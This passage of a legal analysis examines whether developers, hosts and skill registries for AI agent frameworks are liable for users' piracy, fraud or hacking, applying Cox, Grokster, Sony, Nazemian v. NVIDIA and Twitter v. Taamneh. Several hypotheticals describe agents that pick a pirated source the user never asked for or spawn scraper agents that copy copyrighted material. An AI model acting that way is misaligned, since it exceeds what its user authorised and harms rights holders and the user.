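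Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had closed off other kinds of liability without a meaningful explanation. *Grokster* had expressly left room for fault-based rules from the common law, including aiding and abetting, which requires an intent to help the wrongdoer succeed. Sotomayor would have let courts infer that intent, in some cases, from a defendant's knowledge that infringement was substantially certain to follow. Cox lacked that knowledge because it could not tell from a notice about a family's connection which member of the household had infringed, or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password.

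Sotomayor also warned that internet providers would lose their reason to act against piracy. Congress had protected them from copyright claims on condition that they adopt a policy for terminating repeat infringers, and a provider that faces no realistic claim doesn't need that protection.

Sotomayor's disagreement with the majority could matter more for AI agents than it did for Cox. Suppose a subscriber asks a hosted agent to download a particular film from a pirate site, and the company's servers process the request and generate each step. If the company's staff learn of this and let it continue, they do so knowing which account is infringing and which film it is copying. A court following Sotomayor's approach might infer that the company intended to help. Under the majority's approach that knowledge is not enough, although the copyright owner could still argue that the company made the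 copy itself.

### Nazemian v. NVIDIA

The chip maker NVIDIA also supplies the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit that companies use to build and train their own language models. Like an agent framework, it is a general-purpose package made of many parts. Three authors, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, are suing NVIDIA over the training of its own models. In January 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let them add a claim about NVIDIA's customers, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bad news for NVIDIA* (2026).

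The new claim concerned scripts, or short programs, that NVIDIA allegedly gave customers. The scripts downloaded a text collection called The Pile and prepared it for training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit* puts The Pile at more than 800 gigabytes. One component, Books3, contained about 196,640 books, which the authors say came from a pirate library and included their own.

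NVIDIA asked the court to dismiss the claim. In a brief filed nine days after the *Cox* decision, NVIDIA (2026) argued that the court should judge the framework as a whole. Customers could use it to train models on licensed or public-domain text, recognise speech or analyse biological molecules. NVIDIA compared the framework to Cox's internet service and warned that, under the authors' theory, the supplier of any compiler or cloud platform could be liable for its misuse.

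NVIDIA also disputed the description of the scripts. It said that the download was an optional setting, that a customer had to modify the script to fetch anything, and that the same code worked with any dataset, including the customer's own. It added that it had never promoted the framework as a tool for infringement, and that the authors had not identified any customer who had used it to download The Pile.

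On 5 May, Tigar let the contributory claim proceed. He agreed with the plaintiffs that the lawful use test should be applied to the scripts. He wrote that the scripts, unlike Sony's recorders or Cox's internet service, "are alleged to have no other purpose than to speed up" infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, he also accepted that supplying such code could be inducement, because advertising is only one example of an inducing act. He inferred knowledge from the allegation that NVIDIA had trained its own models on The Pile before giving customers the scripts.

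TorrentFreak's headline *NVIDIA's Shadow Library Scripts 'Have No Other Purpose' Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026) overstates the result, because at this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) emphasises that the authors suing NVIDIA still have to prove what the scripts were for. They will also have to show that at least one customer infringed.

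Tigar is a trial judge, so his ruling does not bind other courts. He has since allowed the authors to file another amended complaint, which adds theories about the unauthorised distribution of works through the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Nazemian Dubus v NVIDIA*. The new theories do not settle whether the test should apply to the scripts or to the framework.

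### Framework, module or template

Whether a court tests the scripts or the whole framework probably decides the "tailored to infringement" part of the case. Almost any large software package has substantial lawful uses, so if courts always tested the whole package, a company could protect a program that only copies from a pirate library by bundling it into an office suite.

Testing ever smaller parts creates the opposite problem. NVIDIA says the script was a general downloader with an optional setting for The Pile. If so, the part that served only The Pile might be an address and a few lines of configuration. A court that tested parts this small could find a single-purpose part in almost any program. For example, a web browser's developer would be liable for a bookmark to a pirate site.

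*Sony* offers some guidance on how far relief should extend. Stevens wrote that a copyright owner could not win against a seller of copying equipment unless the relief affected only the owner's works, or the owner spoke for virtually all copyright holders. Taking the Betamax off the market would have deprived people of lawful recordings of football and *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*. By contrast, removing one downloader from NVIDIA's framework would not stop anyone from using the framework to recognise speech.

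This suggests that a court should ask whether the developer could remove part of the package without depriving users of a substantial lawful use. If so, the public's interest in the rest of the package is no reason to protect that part. Tigar did not state the rule this way, but it would explain why he could focus on the scripts without threatening the whole framework. It would also prevent courts from dividing a general downloader into lines of code, because removing the lines that do the downloading would disable it for lawful datasets too.

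NVIDIA would still have a serious defence under this approach. The Pile contained much besides Books3, and a customer might have wanted only the other material. If so, even a script dedicated to The Pile had a lawful use, and NVIDIA could argue that the use was substantial. NVIDIA might also show that its customers' copying was fair use, as Sony did with time-shifting. If a court agreed, there would be no infringement for which to hold NVIDIA responsible.

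Developers often publish templates, which are ready-made projects that users copy and adapt. A template for an agent may consist mostly of instructions in plain English. One might contain instructions to collect and summarise articles from addresses the user supplies, and another might contain instructions to build a library of current bestsellers from a named pirate site. Both could use the same browser and file tools. Under the reasoning in *Nazemian*, the bestseller template could count as tailored to infringement even though it contains hardly any code.

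### Applying the test to an agent framework

OpenClaw as a whole would easily pass the test, since none of its everyday uses depends on infringement. Its browser and command-line access also have plenty of lawful uses. Under *Cox*, the maintainers would not become contributory infringers merely by learning that some users were telling their agents to download pirated films.

The result is predictable because a general agent can do most of what a person can do at a computer. The Betamax test is good at distinguishing a video recorder from a device with only one serious use, such as the television descramblers that Breyer thought it would not protect, but it does not distinguish a carefully built agent framework from a reckless one, since both can do lawful work.

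A skill can fail the test more easily. If a developer ships a skill whose only function is to fetch books from a pirate library, the skill closely resembles the alleged NVIDIA scripts. It shouldn't matter much that users have to switch the skill on, because NVIDIA's similar argument about an optional download did not end the case against the company. If a stranger uploads the skill to the ClawHub registry, the stranger made the tool for infringement. The registry has many lawful uses, although its operator's conduct could give rise to other claims.

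Agents also remove the need to package such a tool. NVIDIA's engineers allegedly wrote their scripts in advance and gave them to customers. An agent with command-line access can write an equivalent script when a user asks for the books. The copyright owner suffers the same loss, but the framework's developer has distributed nothing tailored to infringement. As models get better at programming, a rule aimed at ready-made parts will cover fewer of the ways people infringe.

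Lawful uses would be difficult to count if a court wanted numbers, because the result depends on the unit. An agent might call its tools 200 times to prepare one report and copy a single pirated article in the process. Then 99.5 per cent of the tool calls could be lawful, even though the only report was not prepared entirely lawfully. Developers who cannot see what users ask for could survey them, as Sony did, or collect examples of lawful use, which satisfied Breyer in *Grokster* but not Ginsburg. The evidence for a general-purpose framework should be strong enough under either justice's view.

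### The case for easy protection

Breyer defended a generous test mainly because developers can apply it before they release anything. A rule that weighed lawful against unlawful uses case by case would leave them guessing how a court might later assess their business plans and technical choices. A developer who guessed wrong could owe statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving a loss and which start at $750 for each infringed work. For the 10,017 works in *Cox*, even the minimum would come to about $7.5 million. Few volunteers would publish a free framework if other people's use of it could expose them to that risk.

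Breyer also noted that early uses are a poor guide to later ones. The *Sony* opinion does not mention the film-rental business that grew up around the video recorder. OpenClaw changed faster than the video recorder did. A court examining it in November 2025 would have seen a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Judges are badly placed to predict such changes, or to decide which filters are feasible when experts disagree. In *Grokster*, the studios said filtering out infringing files was easy, while several computer scientists with no apparent stake in the case thought it was not.

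A lawful use test that is easy to meet makes copyright harder to enforce. In *Grokster*, the Court acknowledged that when many people infringe with the same product, suing its distributor may be the only practical way to enforce the law. The argument applies to agents too, since an owner may struggle to trace thousands of private users who each copied a few works. But a broad liability rule would also harm users who copied nothing unlawfully, because they might lose the tool or pay more for it. The better compromise is to protect the general framework while allowing claims over parts that serve only infringement.

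### Does the video recorder still fit?

Sony sold a finished machine and could not see how buyers used it afterwards. An agent framework interprets new instructions throughout its use, and its developer may host it, update it or receive reports from it. *Sony* gives some support to the objection that these differences matter. Justice Stevens distinguished Sony's position from earlier cases in which the defendant had a continuing relationship with the infringer and could control the use of the copyrighted work.

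After *Cox*, however, a continuing connection with users is not enough to defeat the defence. Cox won even though it received notices about accounts and could identify them and cut them off. A developer that only publishes code and updates has much less contact with users. Lower courts may still look for exceptions. Within a week of *Cox*, a federal judge in California distinguished it in a suit alleging that Twitter ignored takedown notices.

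A more serious difference is that the agent interprets instructions. If a user asks an agent for a copy of a new novel, expecting it to buy one, the agent might download a pirated copy instead. Unlike a Betamax owner, who chose what to record, she did not choose the unlawful method.

Even so, the example does not show that the developer intended infringement, and *Cox* requires intent. This requirement may produce an odd result because, as Ochoa notes, direct copyright infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent. The user could therefore be liable for a copy she never wanted, while the developer whose software helped select the source escapes contributory liability. She could reply that she did not choose what to copy, unlike the customer in *Cablevision*. If a court accepted that and found no other direct infringer, the contributory claim against the developer would also fail.

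A framework developer can also add a warning or a block to its next release, whereas Sony could not change the video recorders it had already sold. Under *Grokster* and *Cox*, failing to add such a precaution does not by itself prove an intent to promote infringement, so a developer can omit an easy precaution and still be protected from contributory copyright claims. In a negligence claim, however, that omission would be central, because the claimant would not have to prove that the developer wanted the harm.

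## Inducement, control and notice

A developer whose framework has many lawful uses can still lose a copyright case if the owner of a copied film or book proves that the developer encouraged the copying, or made money from copying it could have stopped. Some owners also argue that a company becomes liable by ignoring a notice about particular infringing material, although *Cox* has made that argument much harder. All these claims depend on how the developer behaved and what it earned, so evidence of lawful uses is at best a partial answer.

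### What Grokster and StreamCast did

In the early 2000s, while record companies were suing the music-swapping service Napster, two smaller companies, Grokster and StreamCast, tried to attract its users. Each gave away a program that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. No central server handled the requests, so the companies could not see who was copying what. But they conceded that most downloads infringed copyright.

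The Ninth Circuit decided for the companies because the programs had lawful uses and the companies did not know of specific infringements when they could have acted on them. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. Justice David Souter wrote, in an opinion reproduced by the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO, that a company is liable for its users' infringements if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The copyright owner must prove that object through the company's clear statements or other active steps.

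The most important evidence concerned Napster's users. StreamCast gave away a Napster-compatible program to collect their e-mail addresses and promote its own software, Morpheus, to them. It drafted advertisements calling itself the "#1 alternative to Napster", and an executive wrote about capturing 32 million users when Napster closed. The chief technology officer said the goal was to get sued, because that was the best way to get into the news. There was less evidence against Grokster, which had chosen a name that resembled Napster's, placed codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it, and sent out a newsletter promoting popular copyrighted music. Both companies also helped users who wrote in asking how to play copyrighted films they had downloaded.

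The Court also relied on the fact that neither company had tried to develop a filter. StreamCast had even turned down an offer of help with monitoring and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of watching for infringement. Finally, both companies sold advertising that appeared while people used the programs, so they earned more as use grew, and most of that use was infringing.

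Souter wrote that the advertising income alone would not have justified an inference of unlawful intent. In a footnote, he added that a court could not hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product had substantial lawful uses and there was no other evidence of intent. Knowing that users infringe was not enough for liability either, nor was providing ordinary technical support or updates. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without a final finding of liability.

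### Evidence against a framework developer

The Ninth Circuit's *17.21 Secondary Liability*, a model jury instruction with commentary, lists four elements of inducement: distributing a product, infringement by others, the object of promoting infringement, and causation. It adds that the rule covers online services. With an agent framework, the parties would probably argue most about whether the developer distributed it to promote infringement.

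Marketing is an obvious source of evidence of inducement. A promise that an agent can do anything a person can do at a computer includes piracy but does not single it out. Sony had urged customers to "build a library" of recordings, and the Court in *Grokster* noted that this was not necessarily infringing. A promise that an agent can read any newspaper without a subscription would be much harder to explain as promoting lawful use.

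National Law Review's *Copy That* (2026) warns AI companies that a claimant may also treat tutorials, example prompts and default workflows as a guide to infringement. An example prompt that asks for this week's most popular film from a named pirate site comes close to instructing users how to infringe, which Souter gave as a standard example of inducement. A default workflow may be even stronger evidence, because it operates whether or not the user reads the documentation. If a framework's research workflow used a pirate library whenever it encountered a paywall, the developer would have to explain why it chose that library. Morpheus had a similar feature that let users search for "Top 40" songs, which were inevitably copyrighted.

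A bundled skill for downloading pirated books may fail the lawful use test on its own, as the scripts in the NVIDIA case allegedly do. It is also evidence of why the developer distributed the framework. If a court concludes that the developer meant the whole package to attract pirates, the lawful uses of the other parts no longer protect the developer.

The absence of a copyright filter proves much less. OpenClaw runs shell commands without a confirmation step by default, which makes every task easier, including unlawful copying. The maintainers say they wanted a smoother experience, which is plausible and unrelated to copyright. A court would be more suspicious of a developer that built a filter and then removed it to win back users who had complained about losing access to pirated films.

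Internal messages could help prove inducement where the public evidence is incomplete. NVIDIA argued that inducement requires outward-facing promotion. That is hard to reconcile with *Grokster*, where the Court relied on StreamCast's draft advertisements without knowing whether the company had ever released them. Souter explained that such a message matters because it proves the defendant's purpose. It is less clear whether a cynical message followed by an ordinary software release would still be enough, since *Cox* requires active encouragement through specific acts.

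Much of an open-source project's internal discussion is public, and hundreds of people may take part, so a court would have to decide whose statements to attribute to the project. PPC Land's *Tesla loses bid to dismiss copyright claim over Musk repost on X* (2026) describes a similar question in a suit against Tesla over a drone video that Elon Musk had reposted. Judge Josephine Staton applied ordinary agency law, under which a court considers whether a person had authority to act for the company and whether the company had a right to control that person. She found it plausible that Musk had posted on Tesla's behalf, partly because he routinely used the account for company messages.

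On that approach, a founder's posts about a framework could easily count against the organisation behind it, while a volunteer's joke in a chat channel probably would not. Bug reports would need closer attention. A maintainer who repairs a general download tool is providing ordinary support, but one who restores the agent's access to a pirate site in response to a complaint is acting much more like Grokster when it helped users play their copied films.

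### Acts that nobody chose

Grokster's users chose the songs they copied. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a comprehensive report on market trends. CreatorBot then designs and launches several other agents, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful, and the developer can point to the software's lawful uses.

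Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how an AI system operated and use the results as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of goals would be a proxy for intent, its capacity for prediction a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture a proxy for the standard of care. A court would place these findings in a causal graph of the people, organisations and AI systems involved, and use it to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Mukherjee and Chang call operational agency a legal fiction and compare it to corporate personhood, but they do not want AI systems to become legal persons.

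The method could help find a human decision that the agent's behaviour has obscured. Perhaps the ScraperBots went to a pirate library because the developer instructed them in the system prompt to prefer it to paid sources. The developer would then have chosen the infringing source, even though the user knew nothing about it. *Grokster* does not seem to require that the developer persuade the user of anything, as long as the developer distributed the software for the purpose of infringement and infringement resulted.

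But the developer may have made no such decision. An agent can pursue a goal persistently by means its developer never wanted. A court that treated that persistence as a substitute for the developer's intent would be presuming intent from the way a product works, which *Sony* forbids for a product with substantial lawful uses. Relying on weak safety architecture would conflict with Souter's footnote about missing filters. The model's predictions are also a doubtful proxy for the developer's foresight, because a model can predict which step will complete a task without predicting that the step will infringe a copyright, and its developer may have predicted neither.

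A developer can therefore induce an act that its user did not choose, but only if the developer chose it. If neither chose it, the claim fails for lack of purpose. It may also fail for lack of a direct infringer, since Mukherjee and Chang think a general request is too remote from the copying to make the user liable. Their proposal fits negligence better, because the claimant must prove that the developer was careless about a foreseeable harm, not that it wanted the harm.

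### Profiting from infringement one could stop

Vicarious liability in copyright grew out of the rule that employers answer for their employees. According to the Ninth Circuit's *17.20 Secondary Liability*, the copyright owner must show that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise or control the infringement and received a direct financial benefit from it. The owner does not have to prove that the defendant knew of the infringement or wanted to promote it. In *Napster* (2001), the Ninth Circuit held that the Betamax defence does not apply to vicarious liability, so the maker of a general-purpose tool has no special protection against such a claim.

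Control requires both a legal right to stop the infringement and a practical ability to do so. Napster had both, because it could search its index for song titles and shut users out. But Google was unlikely to be liable for infringing pictures on the websites in its image search results, because it could not compare every image on the internet with every copyrighted one.

The Ninth Circuit was fairly demanding of defendants in *Rearden, LLC v. Walt Disney Pictures* (Koh, 2025), a dispute over Disney's 2017 film *Beauty and the Beast*. A visual-effects contractor had used facial-capture software that belonged to Rearden. A jury held Disney vicariously liable and awarded $250,638, but Judge Tigar, who is also hearing the NVIDIA case, threw out the verdict because he thought the evidence did not show that Disney could have identified the infringement. The Ninth Circuit reversed him. Disney's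 representatives had attended every capture session, and its contract allowed it to end the work over infringement. The court found it enough that Disney could have recognised the use as potentially infringing, even though a separate lawsuit over who owned the software was still undecided.

Cox avoided vicarious liability in the Fourth Circuit in 2024, before its victory in the Supreme Court, because the record labels had not proved the other element, a direct financial benefit. Goldman quotes the Fourth Circuit's reasoning in *Internet Access Providers Can Be Contributorily Liable for Subscribers’ Infringements*. Cox charged a flat monthly fee and would have received the same money if every subscriber had stopped infringing. The labels had evidence that about 13 per cent of Cox's traffic came from file-sharing and that more than 99 per cent of the file-sharing was infringing, and they pointed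 out that Cox charged more for faster connections. The court found no proof that anyone had chosen Cox, or paid for a faster connection, in order to infringe. The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the decision, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

Courts differ on how direct the benefit must be. Goldman points out that Napster never earned any revenue, yet the Ninth Circuit found it had a direct financial interest because infringing music drew people to the service. He thinks the Fourth Circuit required a closer connection between infringement and profit.

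The authors suing NVIDIA failed on both elements of their vicarious claim. According to Loeb & Loeb, Tigar found that they had alleged that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it had the legal right or practical ability to stop customers from obtaining or using infringing material. He also found that they had alleged no facts showing that access to The Pile attracted customers. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that he dismissed the claim without prejudice, which left the authors free to try again.

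### Free and paid frameworks

The developer of a free framework that runs on other people's computers has a strong defence on control, because it cannot see what an agent is copying or switch the agent off. A copyright owner might reply that the developer could add a block to its next release. But the Ninth Circuit has distinguished declining to use a power to make infringers stop, which supports vicarious liability, from failing to change one's own operations, which does not, even if the failure helps infringers.

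Offering a framework for free is a less reliable defence. Grokster gave its program away and earned money from advertising, and Napster had no revenue. The developer of a free framework might gain donations, sponsorship or customers for another product. The copyright owner would still need to connect that benefit to infringement, and the claim would fail anyway if the developer lacked control.

A company that hosts agents for paying customers is much more exposed. It can suspend accounts, and users' requests pass through its servers in readable form. Google could not have compared every picture on the internet with every copyrighted picture, but a host could have a language model review requests and flag a request for a newly released film from a pirate site. The host might object that reviewing everything would be expensive or invade its customers' privacy. After *Rearden*, however, it could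 not defend itself by saying it was unsure whether a particular copy infringed. Disney had made a similar objection about supervising more than 200 vendors, and the Ninth Circuit thought a jury could reject it.

The host's pricing could then decide the case. A flat subscription looks like Cox's monthly fee. A host that charges per task or by the amount of text processed earns money from every infringing run and would lose that money by stopping the run. That is a more direct benefit than Cox received, although a court following the Fourth Circuit would probably still want evidence that customers came, or spent more, because they could infringe.

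When a framework is installed locally, the model provider is the company most like this host. It receives the agent's context, can cut off an account and often charges by the token. A copyright owner looking for a defendant with both control and income may therefore have a better claim against the provider than against the framework's developer.

The control element also gives developers a reason not to monitor or control how their software is used. Logs, central monitoring and a remote off switch can prevent harm, but they also help a claimant prove that the developer could have stopped an infringement. In *Napster*, the Ninth Circuit said that a company must exercise its right to police "to its fullest extent" to escape vicarious liability. A developer that monitors its users only a little may therefore face a greater risk of copyright liability than one that does not monitor them at all.

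### Ignoring a notice

The photographer Michael Grecco's company says it sent Twitter takedown notices for 111 photographs that users had posted, and that Twitter did nothing. On 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong of the federal district court for the Central District of California let the company's claims for direct, contributory and vicarious infringement go ahead. She excluded only 38 photographs, because the company had sued too late over them.

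For the contributory claim, Frimpong applied the older rule that a company is liable if it knows of specific infringing material on its system and fails to take simple measures against it. She distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Twitter had received detailed notices and removed nothing, and because Grecco alleged that Twitter had acted wilfully (Goldman, 2026, *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*). Goldman objects that Cox also received many notices and took no action. He suspects that Frimpong had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court decided *Cox*.

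That overstates the similarity, since Cox did send warnings and suspend some accounts. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) relies on this difference to suggest that a company with an active compliance programme is in a better position than one that ignores specific notices. The distinction is sensible, but it is not part of the rule in *Cox*, which requires either inducement or a service tailored to infringement. Frimpong herself found that failing to remove the photographs did not show an aim of promoting infringement, and Twitter has substantial lawful uses. The contributory part of her ruling therefore conflicts with *Cox* unless a higher court limits *Cox* to companies that do not host the infringing material. Twitter's owner, X Corp., had already argued in another case that the old rule no longer applied, in its *Notice of Supreme Court Decision and Request for a Status Conference*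 (2026), filed two days after *Cox*.

Other judges in the same district have taken *Cox* more literally. According to Goldman's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, in July 2026 one of them dismissed a songwriter's claim that eBay had knowingly left up listings for karaoke machines containing his music. eBay had apparently removed the listings he reported, and he wanted it to keep similar ones from appearing, so the facts were better for eBay than for Twitter. But in August the court also dismissed his claim that YouTube had knowingly left some infringing videos online. That decision is hard to reconcile with Frimpong's.

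Staton then let the claim over Musk's repost proceed on 2 September. She read *Cox* as a case about providing a service to the general public, and held that a company could still be liable for actively spreading a copy it knew was infringing. The law in the Ninth Circuit remains uncertain. The circuit's model jury instruction, revised in June, still lets a jury find liability for a material contribution, while the commentary quotes the stricter rule from *Cox*.

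*Cox* did not address the other two claims against Twitter, for direct and vicarious infringement. On the direct claim, Frimpong reasoned that Twitter controlled whether the photographs stayed online, so leaving them up was its own "active display" of them. Goldman thinks this conflicts with *Cablevision*, and a judge in northern California rejected a similar argument against YouTube in June. Frimpong's reasoning would also let a copyright owner turn almost any host into a direct infringer by sending an e-mail. The vicarious claim has a firmer basis, since Twitter could have removed the photographs. But Frimpong accepted the bare allegation that the photographs brought in traffic and revenue, and Grecco may find it hard to prove that anyone joined Twitter to see them.

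### A registry that hosts an infringing skill

A skill registry such as ClawHub stores files that strangers upload, so its legal position is closer to Twitter's than to that of a developer who only publishes code. Suppose a publisher notifies the registry that a skill contains the full text of one of the publisher's manuals, and the registry does nothing. The registry could face all three kinds of claim under Frimpong's approach. Under the approach in the eBay and YouTube cases, the contributory claim would fail unless the registry had encouraged the infringement, for example by featuring the skill after reading the notice. The vicarious claim would depend on whether the registry earned anything from the skill, so a registry that takes a commission on each sale is more vulnerable than a free one.

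The registry can avoid most of this uncertainty by qualifying for a safe harbour under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 512(c) protects companies from damages for copyright infringement in material they store for users. To qualify, the registry must give the Copyright Office a contact for notices, adopt and reasonably carry out a policy for terminating repeat infringers, and promptly remove material once it receives a valid notice or otherwise learns of the infringement. It loses the protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. A registry that omits these steps is not liable for that reason alone.

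The safe harbour less clearly covers a skill that contains no copyrighted text but downloads books from a pirate library. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar question in *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013), which concerned websites that stored torrent files, the small files that help people find and exchange films. The court held that section 512(c) can also cover infringing activity that uses the stored material. Fung still lost, partly because he had encouraged infringement and ignored obvious signs of it. A registry should therefore treat a notice about such a skill as seriously as a notice about a copied manual.

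### Malicious skills and Section 230

The copyright safe harbour does not cover claims about a skill that steals passwords. The relevant protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, so it cannot replace the safe harbour in a federal copyright case. For most other civil claims, it gives much stronger protection than the safe harbour gives against copyright claims, because a service keeps its protection even if it ignores a notice. The Fourth Circuit established this in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), reasoning that a service facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever people complained about.

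Under Section 230, software can count as information provided by someone else. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied the statute to claims that Apple had allowed its App Store to distribute a fake cryptocurrency wallet that stole users' money. A registry that merely hosts a malicious skill could make the same argument, even if a security firm had reported the skill weeks earlier. That result would be harsh for a user whose passwords the skill stole, because the registry may be the only party anyone can find.

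Section 230 does not protect a registry from claims based on its own conduct. In *Diep*, the court held that it did not bar claims over Apple's assurances that its store was safe, although those claims failed for another reason. A registry that marks a skill as "verified" without checking it could face a similar claim. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit also allowed a claim that a networking site for models had failed to warn its users about two men who were using it to find victims, because a warning would not have required the site to remove anything its users had posted. The court did not decide whether the site had a duty to warn, but a user could make a comparable argument against a registry that learned of a malicious skill and did not warn the people who had already installed it.

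Section 230 gives a framework developer no similar protection for code it wrote. If the framework installs skills without asking, or runs them with access to every password on the computer, an injured user can base the claim on those choices rather than on the registry's hosting.

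## Fraud, hacking and other wrongs outside copyright

The Betamax defence belongs to copyright law. The Supreme Court borrowed it from patent law, but in the same opinion declined to borrow the equivalent rule from trademark law. No general rule protects the maker of a tool merely because most people use it lawfully. If scammers use an agent framework to defraud pensioners, or an agent built with it breaks into a hospital's network, the developer's liability depends on the law of fraud or hacking. The framework's widespread lawful use is at most evidence in the developer's favour.

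Liability for helping a wrongdoer varies by field of law. In the trademark case *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), generic drug makers sold capsules that looked like a branded medicine, and some pharmacists used the resemblance to sell the generic under the brand's name. Although the capsules had an obvious lawful use, the Court said that a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying a customer it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing the trademark. In copyright, after *Cox*, knowingly supplying an infringer is not enough. In securities law, investors cannot use the main federal anti-fraud provision to sue someone who merely helped another person commit fraud, although the government can sue such a helper.

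### Twitter v. Taamneh

The closest thing to a common rule is liability for aiding and abetting, which many states recognise for civil wrongs. The Supreme Court explained it most fully in a terrorism case. In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, and Islamic State claimed responsibility. One victim's relatives sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal statute that lets victims of international terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to it. They alleged that the group had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, that recommendation algorithms had spread its posts, and that the companies knew this and removed too little.

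In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously applied a three-part test from a 1983 appeals court decision, *Halberstam v. Welch*. The person the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must have been generally aware, when it helped, of playing a part in illegal activity. It must also have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. In *Halberstam*, the defendant was a burglar's partner who kept accounts and typed letters for his trade in stolen goods. The court held her liable for his killing of a householder during a burglary, though she was not there and had not planned it.

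*Halberstam* also lists six factors for deciding whether help was substantial: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, its relationship with the wrongdoer, its state of mind and how long it helped. Justice Clarence Thomas warned lower courts not to treat these as a checklist. The factors help courts identify "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

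The claim against the platforms failed that standard. The platforms had offered Islamic State the same service they offered everyone else, and their algorithms matched posts to users regardless of content. The relatives did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. They mainly complained that the companies had failed to remove the group, and Thomas found no duty that would make this failure count as assistance. He noted that criminals also use mobile phones and e-mail, and that a phone company would not normally be said to aid and abet a drug deal arranged over its network.

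The opinion also treats knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so a court will require less proof of culpable intent where the help was direct and extensive. It says a supplier might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group goods so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable. Thomas cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug wholesaler that had for years sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than any medical practice could use. Morphine has lawful uses, but the quantities left little doubt that the doctor was using it unlawfully.

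### Smith & Wesson v. Mexico

Two years later the Court applied the same ideas to guns. A 2005 statute blocks most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. Congress would have had little need for it if lawful uses protected the maker of every tool. The statute makes an exception if the maker knowingly violated a law on the sale or marketing of firearms and the violation caused the harm. Mexico sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor, alleging that they had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying the cartels.

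Mexico's main accusations were that the manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were breaking the law, refused to impose controls such as a ban on bulk sales, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to cartel members. One pistol bore the name of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the gun manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that to be liable for aiding a crime, a defendant must take part in it as something it wants to bring about. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted, or the dealers who made them. The manufacturers mostly sold to wholesalers, who supplied the dealers. Their failure to police the dealers was an omission, and the guns said to appeal to cartels also appealed to many law-abiding buyers. On this reasoning, an ordinary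 merchant does not become an accomplice to every misuse of its goods just because it knows some customers will misuse them.

Lawful uses helped the manufacturers here in a different way than they helped Sony, by making it harder to infer that the manufacturers wanted the illegal sales. If Mexico had shown that a manufacturer arranged shipments with a particular trafficker, having millions of law-abiding customers would not have protected that manufacturer from liability.

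### A developer who knows about the scams

Suppose the maintainers of a free agent framework read in the news that some operators use it for romance scams, in which an agent courts lonely people online and then asks them for money. The maintainers keep publishing updates. Their position is much like that of the gun manufacturers, but they have even less contact with the wrongdoers because anyone can download the code without an order or an account. General knowledge of misuse would probably not make them liable under either Supreme Court decision.

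A maintainer could be liable if an operator complained in the project's chat channel that victims kept noticing the agent's fake bank details, and the maintainer rewrote the tool to make those details more convincing. The maintainer would then know about a particular fraud and have helped with the deception itself. It would make little difference that other users used the same tool to fill in genuine invoices.

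Marketing a tool to criminals can have the same effect. Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling another computer remotely. IT departments routinely use such programs, and Huddleston said he wrote his for lawful customers. But he advertised it on a forum popular with hackers, and buyers used it to steal passwords and spy through webcams. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, admitting that he intended some buyers to use the program maliciously, and was sentenced to 33 months in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether the advertising alone would have proved his intent.

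A company that hosts agents faces a greater risk of liability than a publisher of code. Once a bank has reported an account for fraud, the host knows which customer is committing it. The host could cite *Taamneh* and argue that it merely failed to close the account. But Twitter carried messages that Islamic State had written, whereas the host's servers would be generating the lies and sending them to the victims. This looks much more like active help, so a court applying the sliding scale could accept weaker proof of intent.

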